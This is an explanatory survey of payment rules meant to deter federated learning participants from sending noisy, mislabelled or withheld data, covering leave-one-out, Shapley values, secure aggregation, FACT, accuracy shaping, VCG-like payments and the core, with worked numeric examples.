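# Whether incentive payments deter federated learning participants from submitting noisy, mislabelled or incomplete data

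## How federated learning works and what the payer can see

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many owners, without gathering the data in one place. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), so that models could learn from photos and typed messages that were too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it in iOS 13.

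In "cross-device" federated learning, the participants are phones or other small devices, possibly billions of them, and any one device will probably take part in a given training task only once. In "cross-silo" learning, they are organisations, typically between 2 and 100, such as hospitals that want a better diagnostic model or banks that want to detect fraud. Most of them take part in every round.

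Taking part in federated learning uses a phone's battery and bandwidth, requires hospital staff to spend time labelling scans, and may benefit a company's rivals. Researchers have therefore proposed paying participants, but the payer cannot inspect the data behind each contribution. A participant can add noise to its data, leave part of it out or label it wrongly, and still return an update in the same form as an honest one. Many payment rules are designed to make this unprofitable by scoring what each participant sends and basing payment on the score.

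### One round of federated averaging

Take a payer who wants a model that reads handwritten digits. The participants hold scanned digits, each with a label that gives the right answer. (MNIST, the standard research collection of this kind, has 70,000 small greyscale images, and experimenters often divide it among simulated participants.)

The payer keeps the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. At the start of a round it picks some participants and sends them the list. Each participant works through its own images in small batches. For each batch it computes how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. After one or more passes over its images it returns the new parameters or, equivalently, the difference from the ones it received. That difference is the update.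 The payer then takes a weighted average:

new parameter = sum over participants k of (nₖ / n) × (participant k's parameter)

Here nₖ is the number of images that participant k trained on, and n is the total for the round. If one participant trained on 600 images and returns 0.5 for some parameter, and another trained on 200 and returns 0.1, the new value is 0.4. The payer sends out the averaged model and the next round begins. Avent and colleagues say that training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

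Weighting by nₖ already lets a participant pull the average towards its own result by overstating how many images it has. The payer cannot count images that stay on the participant's machine, so without some other check it has to trust the reported nₖ. Equal weights would stop overstatement from affecting the average, but a participant with 20 images would then count for as much as one with 20,000.

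In this basic version the payer sees each update and who returned it. It does not see the images or labels, and it does not know how many passes a participant made or whether the participant trained at all. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that nobody supervises local training, so only the participant knows whether it used real data or made some up. The server also has no direct way to detect even a gross accident, such as a software bug that inverts every pixel on a device before training.

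The payer may have a test set, which is its own data for measuring a model's accuracy. If so, it can test the averaged model with and without a given update. This shows only whether the update improved accuracy on those test images, which is not quite the same as whether the data behind the update was honest.

### Bad data and the people who send it

Noisy data has randomly altered inputs. For example, a participant adds grey specks to a scanned 7 but leaves the label "7" in place. Mislabelled data has wrong labels, such as a clean scan of a 7 labelled "1". Incomplete data has a part missing, as when a participant deletes all its 7s before training or withholds half its images from training.

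To vary data quality in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) corrupted the labels. The first of five participants had every label replaced by a random draw, the second had each label replaced with probability 0.75, and so on down to the fifth, whose labels stayed correct. With ten digits, a random draw is still right about one time in ten. They left the images unchanged because visual perception is complicated and it is hard to say how much worse a given blur makes a picture. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but a rule that catches random labels may still miss specks in the images or deleted data.

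Honest data can also look bad. Real data nearly always differs in kind or amount from one participant to another, and researchers call such data non-IID. A participant that never had any 7s will return much the same update as one that deleted them. Avent and colleagues mention sentiment labels. Two honest people can read the same sentence differently, so one participant's correct label can look the same as another's mistake.

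Bad data can come from carelessness, self-interest or malice. A careless sender may use a low-resolution camera or tap the wrong button. A self-interested sender knows the data is bad but sends it because good data costs more than it brings in. A malicious sender wants the model to fail, either generally or in one chosen way, such as classifying green cars as birds. All three can produce identical updates, and a defence that filters updates can work without identifying the sender's motive. A payment rule, however, depends on that motive. It can deter self-interested senders, and careless ones if checking the data costs less than the pay they would lose. It may not deter someone who is willing to lose the money.

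Some work on payment assumes that participants always train honestly. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption because honest training gives everyone the best model, and it considers cheating only afterwards, when participants report scores. The assumption may be right for a few hospitals that badly need the model, but it is much less plausible for a participant that has little use for the model and would have to pay someone to label its scans.

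### What it means for honesty to pay

In game theory, a participant's utility is the payment it receives plus the model's value to it, minus its costs. Authors often leave out one of these terms. Ji and colleagues count the payment and the model's value but not the cost of preparing data. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, count the payment and the costs but not the model's value. A proof that a participant gains more by being honest under one definition may not hold under the other.

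A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a participant at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other participants do. Dominance is a much stronger property, and the difference matters for peer prediction, which pays participants according to how their reports relate to other participants' reports. In a crude version that rewards only agreement, honest labelling is a Nash equilibrium because a participant does best by labelling honestly if everyone else does. But if everyone else labels each 7 as a 1, a participant does best by doing the same, so that shared error is also a Nash equilibrium.

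A truthful mechanism is a payment rule that gives a participant at least as much expected utility for submitting honest data as for any other submission. "Incentive compatible" usually means the same thing. The definition uses expected utility because training and testing involve chance, so a participant who cheats may still gain in a single round. It also allows honest and dishonest data to yield the same expected utility, in which case the participant has no financial reason to be honest.

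Papers also differ in what they mean by truthfulness. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, define it as honest reporting of the resources a participant contributes and of its costs, and Zeng and colleagues use a similar definition. A mechanism can meet that definition without stopping participants from mislabelling all their data. Ji and colleagues apply the term to the dataset itself, the sense relevant to noisy, mislabelled or incomplete data.

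Two further conditions concern the participants' utility and the payer's budget. Individual rationality means that an honest participant does not get negative utility from taking part, so it has no reason to stay away. Budget balance means that total payments do not exceed what the payer has set aside.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Many schemes pay for the amount of data, which is the simplest basis for payment, but a large set of bad images may not improve the model at all. Scores based on marginal contribution measure how much a participant helps by subtracting the group's result without that participant from its result with them. The leave-one-out score makes this comparison once, using the full group.

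Suppose participant A's data alone adds 20 points of accuracy to the starting model, B's alone adds 10, and both together add 24. A's leave-one-out score is 14, the joint gain of 24 minus the 10 that B adds alone. B's score is 4, which is 24 minus 20. The scores add up to 18, 6 points short of the joint gain, because leave-one-out gives neither participant credit for the 6 points that either could have supplied.

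The Shapley value is a participant's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the participants could join. If A joins first it adds 20, and if it joins second it adds 14, so its value is 17. B adds 10 or 4, so its value is 7, and now the total is 24. For N participants the formula is

φ(i) = sum over groups S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the result that group S achieves and |S| is the number of its members. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

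Two invented variations on the example show how the scores behave when the data changes.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, some overlap | 20 | 10 | 24 | 14 and 4 | 17 and 7 |
| Both honest, identical data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| B mislabels part of its data | 20 | 2 | 15 | 13 and −5 | 16.5 and −1.5 |

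In the second case, leave-one-out gives nothing to two honest participants with useful data because each makes the other redundant. In the third, B's score drops below zero under both methods, as the payer wants, but if the payer cannot collect fines, B loses only its fee. A's score also drops a little, although A has done nothing wrong.

The Shapley value is fairer in the second case but takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs a result for every possible group of participants, or 1,024 groups for ten participants and over a million for twenty. Leave-one-out needs only one extra model per participant. VCG-like payments also use a comparison with and without each participant, but pay the participant the gain that its data brings to all the others.

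### Secure aggregation

All these scores require the payer to see each update, and in many systems it does not. Updates can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues note that, for one simple kind of text model, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the standard remedy, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any single one.

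Secure aggregation hides each participant's update behind a random mask that cancels when the server adds the updates together. Suppose participant A's update is the single number 5 and B's is 3, and they agree on a secret random number, 40. A adds it and sends 45, B subtracts it and sends −37, and the server adds the two messages to get 8. In the real protocol, every pair of participants shares a mask containing as many numbers as the update, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number so that masked values look random. Further steps remove the masks left uncancelled when participants drop out partway through.

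The payer can still test the model before and after the round, but it cannot remove A's update to measure its effect. Only A can do that, because only A knows its own update. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues observe that leave-one-out then becomes self-assessment, with each participant computing and reporting the score that sets its own pay. The payer also has to give participants the test set used to score them.

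The Everybody-Else score works out each participant's contribution from figures that the others report, so nobody can inflate their own score. With nine participants and four image collections, its ranking correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with a Shapley-type reference (1 would be the same order), against 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. It ranks participants well but has a flaw as a basis for payment, which the paper's three-player example shows. Participant A adds nothing to any group, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2, so their Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2. Everybody-Else gives A 0.75, a quarter of the total. Working through the formula for the others gives 1 for B and 1.25 for C, so A's share comes entirely out of C's. The paper treats this as a minor drawback compared with the benefit of preventing self-inflation. Participants can still understate their figures to lower the others' scores.

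Pejó and colleagues tracked the totals over many rounds. If a different random group takes part each time, the payer can credit everyone in a round that improves the model more than the previous round did, and mark down everyone in a round that makes it worse. After 100 rounds, these simple rules ranked participants by label quality clearly better than chance, though less accurately as the number of participants grew. The method needs participants who return often but don't take part in every round. It doesn't suit either of the usual settings very well, because phones mostly take part once and organisations mostly take part every time. It also leaks private information, as Pejó and colleagues say, because grading a participant reveals something about that participant's data.

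Cryptography and special hardware may ease this conflict. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022) describes a way to compute Shapley-type scores under encryption for a group of organisations. Each organisation contributes part of the test set, so presumably it could contribute bad test data. In Google's newest design, presented in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload encrypted data instead of updates, and only programs on an approved list can process it, inside sealed hardware on the server. A payer could in principle put a scoring program on that list. The hardware would confirm which program ran, but not whether the labels uploaded by the phone were correct.

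Before choosing a payment rule, the payer needs to estimate how much money and effort a participant would save by cheating, and what the participant would lose through a worse model. The payer also needs to know what it can check, which may be every update against a good test set or only their total. Finally, it needs to know whether the rule would cut pay when the data is bad and only then, because a participant who never had any examples of the digit 7 should not be paid like one who discarded them.

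## Setting the payment: what a participant gains from sending less or worse data

A payment rule deters bad data when sending it costs the participant more than it gains. Honesty pays if

pay lost + value lost through a worse model > cost saved + outside gain

The outside gain is anything the participant gets from elsewhere, such as the advantage of leaving a competitor with a poor model. The inequality has to hold for every kind and amount of bad data the participant might send.

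Suppose that labelling its scans properly costs a participant 50, while random labels cost nothing. The payer offers 120 for good data, and its scoring rule cuts this to 90 when the labels are random. The participant keeps 70 if it is honest and 90 if it cheats, so cheating is the better choice despite the penalty. The fee for random labels would have to fall below 70 to change that. Raising both fees by the same amount wouldn't help, because the participant's choice depends on the difference between them. If the participant also uses the model, and its random labels make the model worth 25 less to it, cheating loses it 55 in total and saves it 50, so honesty is slightly better.

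Scores can also be wrong. Suppose the payer deducts an amount D whenever data looks bad, and that 80% of randomly labelled datasets and 10% of honest ones look bad. Labelling at random then raises the average deduction by 0.7 × D, so D must exceed about 71 to deter someone who saves 50 by doing it. Honest participants lose about 7 each on average, and the payer may have to add that to the fee to keep them.

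By the same arithmetic, a payer can check only some of the participants and deduct more from those it catches. *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (Auricchio, Clough and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to participants who skip training, because requiring a full proof of training takes substantial resources. Such a proof wouldn't expose wrong labels, since a participant can train correctly on mislabelled data. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) extends the economic reasoning to deliberate attackers and aims to make attacks unprofitable.

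A participant's gain depends on what is wrong with its data. Labelling carelessly saves annotation time. Withholding data saves the cost of collecting and processing it, reduces the privacy risk, and may keep something useful from a rival. Adding noise to a finished dataset gains the participant nothing unless the noise hides something private, but using a cheap, noisy sensor saves the price of a better one. A deduction large enough to deter one of these behaviours may be too small to deter another.

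### Withheld data in a large pool

A payer who sees only the final model might pay everyone according to its error, but this becomes difficult as the pool grows because each participant's data affects the error less. Suppose error is inversely proportional to the total number of examples, a form that Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2024) use in *FACT or Fiction* and take from a bound on how fast training converges. A participant who withholds 50 examples from a pool of 1,000 then raises the error by about 5.3% (1,000/950 ≈ 1.053). In a pool of 10,000, withholding 50 raises it by about 0.5%.

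The change in percentage points shrinks even faster as the pool grows, because a larger pool starts with a lower error rate. If 1,000 examples give an error rate of 10%, withholding 50 adds 0.53 points. With 10,000 examples the error rate is 1%, and withholding 50 adds 0.005 points.

If each example costs 1 to label, the participant saves 50 by sending less data. To deter this, the payer must deduct at least 95 per percentage point of error in the small pool and 9,950 in the large one. In the large pool, a test set of 10,000 images can't reliably measure the effect of the missing data. At an error rate of 1%, chance differences in which images are in the test set typically move the result by about 0.1 points, or twenty times that effect. The participant's pay would swing by about 1,000 in either direction for a job that costs 50. Honesty would still be better on average, but few people would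 accept that much risk.

### Giving a better model for more data

Some participants join because they want the model, so the payer can reward them with accuracy instead of money. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, work out how. Their running example is a government that makes self-driving car companies share their driving data. Each company's utility is the accuracy of the model it receives, minus its cost c for each of the m examples it contributes:

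utility = a(m) − c × m

Each additional example raises accuracy by less than the one before, so a company working alone stops collecting data when the next example would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. One of the paper's accuracy curves is a(m) = best accuracy − 2√(k/m), where m is the number of examples and k measures the difficulty of the task. With a best accuracy of 0.95, k = 1 and a cost of 0.001 per example, the company collects 100 examples and reaches an accuracy of 0.75. Subtracting the data cost of 0.1 leaves a utility of 0.65.

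In ordinary federated learning, ten such companies would all receive the model trained on everyone's data. If one of them has slightly lower costs than the rest, it collects its 100 examples, and another example is then worth less to each of the others than it would cost. They therefore collect nothing, and accuracy stays at about 0.75. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in general, a group in their theoretical model collects only as much data as its lowest-cost member would have collected alone. If the task is too expensive for any single participant, the group collects no data.

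Their remedy is "accuracy shaping", in which the server gives a participant a better model for contributing more. Let m\* be the number of examples the participant would collect alone. The accuracy it receives is

- a(m), the accuracy its own data would give, if it contributes up to m\*;
- a(m\*) + (c + ε) × (m − m\*) if it contributes more, where ε is a tiny bonus, until this reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data.

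Above m\*, the accuracy gained from each extra example is worth slightly more than the example costs, so the participant keeps contributing until it earns the full model. The server can make the weaker versions by training on part of the data or by adding noise to the model.

In the ten-company example, each company would now contribute about 261 examples, and the shared model would reach an accuracy of 0.91. Every company receives this model, and the server never has to hand out a worse one. The people who ride in the cars benefit, but the companies gain almost nothing, because the cost of the extra examples offsets the benefit of the extra accuracy and leaves their utility at 0.65.

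To set this schedule, the server must know each participant's costs or be able to verify them. The paper argues that this is sometimes realistic, since anyone can estimate the cost of an hour's driving or of hiring a person to label an image. It also includes a version for unknown costs, in which the server gives up some of the benefit to get honest reports.

The model also assumes that participants hand over genuine, interchangeable examples. A company that invents its 261 examples saves 0.26 in costs. If the fakes neither help nor harm training, its model has an accuracy of 0.909 instead of 0.911, so the saving far exceeds the 0.002 loss in accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that if the data had to stay private, their mechanism would need a way to verify the data and keep out fakes.

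### Participants who lie about their costs

If the server has to ask participants for their costs, they have a reason to exaggerate. Bornstein and colleagues designed FACT (Federated Agent Cost Truthfulness) for this problem. In their model a participant wants to minimise

loss = K / (total examples) + c × m

where K is a constant that depends on the training task. Alone, it would use √(K/c) examples. With K = 10,000 and a cost of 1 per example, that is 100. A participant who claims a cost of 4 appears to have a good reason to use only 50.

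FACT first removes the reason to free-ride on other people's data. The server works out m\* from the reported cost, and the participant agrees to pay

penalty = λ × (m\* − m + s)²

Here λ sets how harsh the penalty is. The server chooses s so that, at m\*, using one fewer example raises the penalty by as much as it saves the participant. The participant then does best by using m\* examples, as many as it would have used alone.

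A contest can discourage participants from lying about their costs. Before training, each participant pays the server the amount it stands to gain by joining. After training, the server randomly divides the participants into groups of three. In each group, the participant with the middle reported cost receives three times the average payment made by the other participants. The other two in the group get nothing back and end up no better off than if they had trained alone.

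A participant that reports a given cost wins with probability 2F(1 − F), where F is the share of participants with lower costs. This probability is highest, at one half, when the reported cost is the median. The proof that honest reporting is best therefore assumes that participants know nothing about each other's costs and that each believes its own cost is typical.

A large hospital may know that its costs are unusually low. If only 10% of the other participants have lower costs, it wins 18% of the time by reporting its true cost and 50% of the time by reporting the median cost. Reporting the higher cost also lets it contribute less data without a larger penalty. Bornstein and colleagues' simulations don't test this case because they drew the rivals' costs from a bell curve centred on the participant's own true cost, which makes every participant typical.

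The experiments show that joining can be worthwhile. With sixteen participants, FACT cut average loss compared with training alone by a factor of up to four on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With skin-lesion images divided among ten simulated hospitals, the reduction was nearly 66%. The loss includes the cost of data as well as the model's error.

However, FACT's truthfulness applies to reported costs, and Bornstein and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious updates. A participant could report its true cost, train on exactly m\* randomly labelled images and face no extra penalty.

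Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025) found a conflict between getting honest reports and getting all the data in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*. In one of their mechanisms, participants who contribute less than the average amount pay those who contribute more, and the payments add up to zero. Everyone contributes all their data at equilibrium, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that they report the amount truthfully. Another version gives participants a reason to report truthfully as long as the others do, but they contribute only part of their data.

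### Participants whose data differs

The rules so far mostly treat examples from different participants as interchangeable. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested this assumption with two participants' data from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share from each participant, repeating the experiment 100 times. The model's error on the first participant's data fell steadily as that participant's share increased.

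This increases the work that free-riding leaves to others. For example, suppose two hospitals both want a model to recognise conditions A and B. One sees A in 98% of its patients and B in 2%, and the other sees the reverse. If each labels a single scan, they will probably cover both conditions. If one contributes nothing, the other has to keep labelling until it meets its rare condition, which takes about 50 scans on average. Neither then has a reason to change, since the idle hospital already has the model it needs and the other can't safely do less. Other equilibria may require less labelling, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that in some cases even the equilibrium with the least labelling requires many times more than cooperation, with no upper limit on the ratio.

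They propose that a central planner ask participants what their data is like, calculate a nearly cheapest division of the work, and pay each participant exactly what its share costs:

payment = cost per example × number of examples

A participant gains nothing by misdescribing its data, because the payment covers whatever work it is assigned and an accurate description helps ensure that the trained model suits it. But the payment formula assumes that every label is correct, so a participant who labels at random can keep the whole payment as profit. Its only loss is the damage to its own model.

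*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) deals with a different temptation, altering the update before sending it. The server calculates charges and rewards from the updates alone, and these payments add up to zero across the group. The paper proves that, under this scheme, participants do best by sending approximately truthful updates.

### Paying for careful labels

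Labelling is work that the payer can't watch. Zhao, Gong and Mao, in *Truthful Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning with Crowdsourced Data Labeling*, assume a participant either makes an effort and labels everything correctly, or makes none and picks labels at random. The payer tests the finished model on an example whose true label it knows, or later finds out, and pays each participant

payment = base amount − Φ × test loss + labelling cost

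The loss measures how wrong the model is, and Φ sets how strongly pay responds to it. If submitting random labels saves one participant 50 in labelling costs and raises the expected loss by 0.02, Φ must be at least 2,500 to offset that saving. The base amount covers computing costs and the loss expected when everyone is honest.

This rule needs only the finished model, so in principle it could work alongside secure aggregation. But it also reduces everyone's payment when one participant is careless. If all participants carry equal weight and have the same Φ, each honest one loses 50 on average when another labels at random. In a large group each participant has less effect on the loss, so Φ has to be larger, and payments depend more on chance.

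Zhao and colleagues prove that honest work is a Nash equilibrium. They assume that labelling costs every participant the same amount, for example about $0.10 per image on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and that the payer knows this cost. They also assume that participants estimate their expected pay from an upper bound on the model's loss, not from the loss itself. If random labels do less damage than the bound implies, the real deduction may be too small to deter anyone.

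In a simulation with ten participants using MNIST digits, when the others were honest, a participant always earned more by labelling properly and reporting its true update. The simulation used a neural network, although the proof requires a simpler loss function with a single lowest point.

Participants may also inherit wrong labels and have to decide whether to correct them. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Stability in Quality-Aware Federated Learning*, model this decision as

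utility = w × accuracy − cost of correcting labels

where w is what a unit of accuracy is worth to the participant. Correcting labels helps everyone, but the participant counts only its own share of the benefit. Suppose ten companies share a model, and one could spend 50 on corrections that would be worth 20 to each of them. After the cost, the group as a whole would be 150 better off, but the company would lose 30, so it leaves the labels alone.

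Yan and colleagues prove that self-interested participants leave more wrong labels than would be best for the group, which makes the model less accurate. The best plan for the group is to clean the worst datasets first, down to a common error rate. In their MNIST experiments, the group lost more from selfish behaviour when the original labels were worse.

A fine of more than 30 would persuade the company in this example to make the corrections, provided the payer could tell whether it had made them. *Incentivizing Efficient Label Denoising in Federated Learning* (2024) adds penalties of this kind and adjusts their size for errors in the payer's estimate of how many labels are wrong. The paper proves that the mechanism can produce the best outcome for the group, leave participants willing to join and avoid a loss for the payer. In simulations with MNIST and CIFAR-10, the mechanism improved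 the model's accuracy by up to 4.4%, but the simulated participants responded to penalties exactly as the theory predicts.

### Posted prices and what the payer takes on trust

A payer can also announce a price and let participants decide how much effort to make. Suppose a participant has 100 wrong labels that cost 1 each to correct and another 100 that cost 3 each. At a price of 2 per correction, it fixes the first 100 and leaves the rest. The payer anticipates this response and chooses the price that best balances accuracy and expense, a setup economists call a Stackelberg game.

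Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Carpe Diem*, describe several such schemes, including some in which participants choose how much effort to spend on cleaning noisy data. They object that many assume the server has information that privacy rules would normally hide from it. They also argue that a single price for all rounds is wasteful, because poor data early in training can do damage that good data later doesn't repair, so their contracts pay more for early effort. In tests, these contracts needed up to 47.6% fewer participants than conventional schemes.

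In *FEDBUD* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the server sets payments, and participants choose how much data to use and how much noise to add. It makes sense to consider both choices together, because a participant paid only for quantity could send a lot of very noisy data. But tying payment to noise changes behaviour only if the server can measure the noise or see its effects.

The rules in this section differ greatly in how much evidence of quality they require.

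| Rule | What the reward depends on | Check on data quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy shaping (Karimireddy and colleagues) | Number of examples and known costs | None |
| FACT (Bornstein and colleagues) | Number of examples and reported costs | None |
| Transfers from small to large contributors (Doshi and colleagues) | Reported number of examples | None |
| Repayment of costs (Procaccia and colleagues) | Number of examples assigned | None; the model assumes correct labels |
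| Labelling reward (Zhao and colleagues) | Loss of the finished model | Indirect, through the group's result |
| Label-correction penalty (*Incentivizing Efficient Label Denoising in Federated Learning*) | Estimated share of wrong labels | Direct, but the estimate may be wrong |

The four rules without a quality check can still suit a group that checks its data another way, such as hospitals that audit one another's records. Without such a check, the rules reward a participant for fabricated examples just as they do for real ones. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023) raises the same objection to earlier schemes for controlling noise, and instead proposes charging participants according to how far their parameters are from the average.

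## Paying for marginal contribution when the payer has a test set

A payer who can see each update and has a test set can measure each participant's marginal contribution and pay for that, without having to trust what participants report about their data. *Efficient Incentive Compatible Secure Data Sharing* (Nix, 2012) points out that a small amount of public data may be enough to test a model even when it is too little to train a good one.

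### The VCG-like payment

The payment takes its name from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a rule from auction theory that makes each participant's payment depend on how its presence affects everyone else. In the version that Ji and colleagues use, participant j gains from the shared model only if it beats the model j could train alone:

gain of j = kⱼ × (accuracy of shared model − accuracy of j's own model), or zero if this is negative

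Here kⱼ is what a point of accuracy is worth to j. Participant i receives

payment to i = the others' total gain from the model with i − their total gain from the model without i

Suppose participant i shares a model with two others. Each of the three could reach 80% accuracy alone, and each values a point of accuracy at 1 unit. Without i, the shared model scores 90%, so the other two gain 10 units each, 20 in total. The payment to i depends on what it sends.

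| What i sends | Shared model | Others' gain | Payment to i | i's own gain | i's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 92% | 24 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Half its data | 91% | 22 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Wrong labels | 86% | 12 | −8 | 6 | −2 |

These utilities leave out the cost of preparing data. If labelling the second half of its scans costs i more than 3, i does better by withholding them. Withholding them is then also better for the group, because the extra scans raise the three participants' total gain by only 3, from 33 to 36. The payment makes i count the others' gains as its own, so i does the extra work when that work adds more to the group's total gain than it costs. By the same arithmetic, i benefits from submitting wrong labels only if correct ones cost more than 18.

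Paying for marginal contribution doesn't limit the payer's total bill. If two hospitals' own models each score 50% and their joint model scores 90%, each hospital raises the other's score by 40 points, so the payer owes each of them 40. It spends 80, the full value of the hospitals' gains, and they also keep the model. The payer therefore needs its own reasons for wanting the model, or a large subsidy.

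In the classical VCG mechanism, participants usually pay the server instead of being paid. Zhang, Wei and Berry, in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, describe a version that measures each participant's loss on its own training data. By that measure, the best model for the others is the one fitted to their data alone, so a newcomer can only make the model worse for them, and it pays for that harm. When loss is measured on a separate test set, a newcomer's data can improve the model for the others, so the VCG-like payment to the newcomer can be positive.

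A classical mechanism would also choose the best combination of participants. Ji and colleagues skip this step because it requires testing every possible group. They use everyone's update and need only one extra model per participant to calculate the payments. In the example, the payer would therefore keep the 86% model. It could return to 90% by dropping i's update, but that would weaken the penalty because i would pay nothing and, if it still received the model, would end up with 10 instead of −2.

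### Why honest data maximises utility

Adding i's own gain to its payment gives

utility of i = everyone's total gain from the shared model − the others' gain from the model without i

Participant i can't affect the last term, since the model in that term is trained without i's data, so i does best by maximizing everyone's total gain. Each gain rises with test accuracy, and the proof assumes that false data never raises expected test accuracy. Honest data then gives i at least as much utility as anything else it could send. Sending nothing counts as false data, so on average an honest participant never lowers the accuracy and never owes money.

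The VCG-like payment's incentive for honesty depends almost entirely on the assumption that honest data gives the highest expected accuracy. Under that assumption, a fixed bonus per point of accuracy also makes honesty the best choice. So does a Shapley value based on test accuracy, provided the assumption holds for every group the participant might join. The VCG-like payment differs in the size of its reward, which matters once honest data costs something to prepare.

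The proof also doesn't account for the fact that the others' average gain can rise while average accuracy falls, because a gain can't fall below zero. Suppose the others' own models are 80% accurate, and honest data would bring the shared model to 81%. Recklessly altered data would bring it to either 70% or 88%, with equal chances. Average accuracy drops to 79%, but each of the others now gains 4 points on average instead of 1, since they lose nothing when the shared model is worse than their own. The payment to i rises accordingly. This can happen only when the shared model could be worse than the participants' own models, as it might be early in training or after a bad round.

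### When false data improves the model

The assumption comes from a 2011 paper by Robert Nix and Murat Kantarcioglu, which Nix reprints in his dissertation. In symbols it is

E[accuracy with true data] ≥ E[accuracy with altered data] + f(distance between the two datasets)

where E means the expected value and f is never negative and grows with the distance. Nix calls the assumption "while not always true, always reasonable", because anyone who trains a model on real data already relies on it.

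The exception Nix discusses is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A little noise in the data can prevent this, and in Ji and colleagues' tests a participant who added 10% noise earned slightly more than an honest one. Nix argues that such cases do no harm, because the payment goes up only if everyone gets a better model. Panoui, Lambotharan and Phan build on this idea in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves for privacy-preserving collaborative classification*, which lets participants add noise to protect their privacy as long as the model stays at least as accurate as it would be without those participants.

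This is a good argument if the payer only wants accuracy and the test set measures it well. But if the test set contains very few 7s, a participant can delete its own 7s and lose almost no pay. A participant who gets hold of the test images can train on them and raise its pay without making the model any better on other images.

Non-IID data is a more serious problem. Ji and colleagues assume that every dataset comes from the same source as the test set. A children's hospital might label all its scans correctly and still lower the model's accuracy on a test set of adults. The hospital would then owe money despite submitting honest data, and could avoid the charge by withholding scans. Participants may also disagree about what makes a model good. Zhang and colleagues find that those with less typical data and relatively many examples have more reason to tamper with training or leave, because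 they want a model that suits their own data. The VCG-like proof excludes this conflict because it measures the model's value to every participant on the same test set.

Even when the assumption holds, participants may earn no more by being honest than by not. As with leave-one-out, two participants with identical data both receive nothing, so neither loses any pay by deleting its whole dataset. They could also agree that one of them will withhold its data. The payer then pays in full for the other's copy, which is no longer redundant, and the pair can split the money. The model is no worse, but the payer has paid for data it would otherwise have got for free.

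### The core: paying groups enough to stay

Because participants can make agreements of this kind, it is not enough to consider them one at a time. Groups can also threaten to leave and train their own model. In game theory, the core is the set of ways to divide a group's total worth so that no smaller group would do better by leaving. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, recommend it for pricing data because sellers who receive less than they could make on their own have a reason to withdraw.

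*Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how payments based on the core can differ from leave-one-out payments. In its simulation, four organisations trained a model to detect network attacks. Removing the bank hurt the model more than removing the university did, so leave-one-out gave the bank more. But the bank's data alone produced a poor model, scoring 0.28 out of 1, while the university and a cloud provider could reach 0.70 together and could credibly threaten to leave. A payment based on the core gave the university more. The core therefore rewards bargaining power, which can differ from the quality of a participant's data.

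In Ji and colleagues' version, every group must include the server, since nobody can train without it. A group's worth is its members' total gain from the model they would train together, plus the server's budget. A division of the total worth is in the core if the shares add up to exactly that total, no share is negative, and every group receives at least what it would be worth on its own.

In the earlier example, if any two of the three participants reach 90% and all three reach 92%, then with a budget of 20 the three are worth 36 + 20 = 56 and any two are worth 20 + 20 = 40. VCG-like payments of 4 each leave every participant with 16 and the server with 8. Any two participants and the server then have 40 together, just enough to keep them from leaving. But with a budget of 10, the server can't afford the 12 it owes, and the VCG-like payments fall outside the core.

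Sometimes no such division exists. Suppose i's data lowers the shared model from 90% to 86%, although i's own model scores 80%. The three participants now gain 6 each, or 18 in total, while the other two would gain 20 by themselves. No participant can end up with less than zero, so no division of 18 gives those two 20, and the core is empty.

In a large group, a tiny drop in accuracy can empty the core. If 50 participants each gain 10 points from the shared model, the core is empty if one group of 49 would each gain about 0.2 points more without the remaining member. Chance differences in training can easily be that large, and overfitting can have the same effect.

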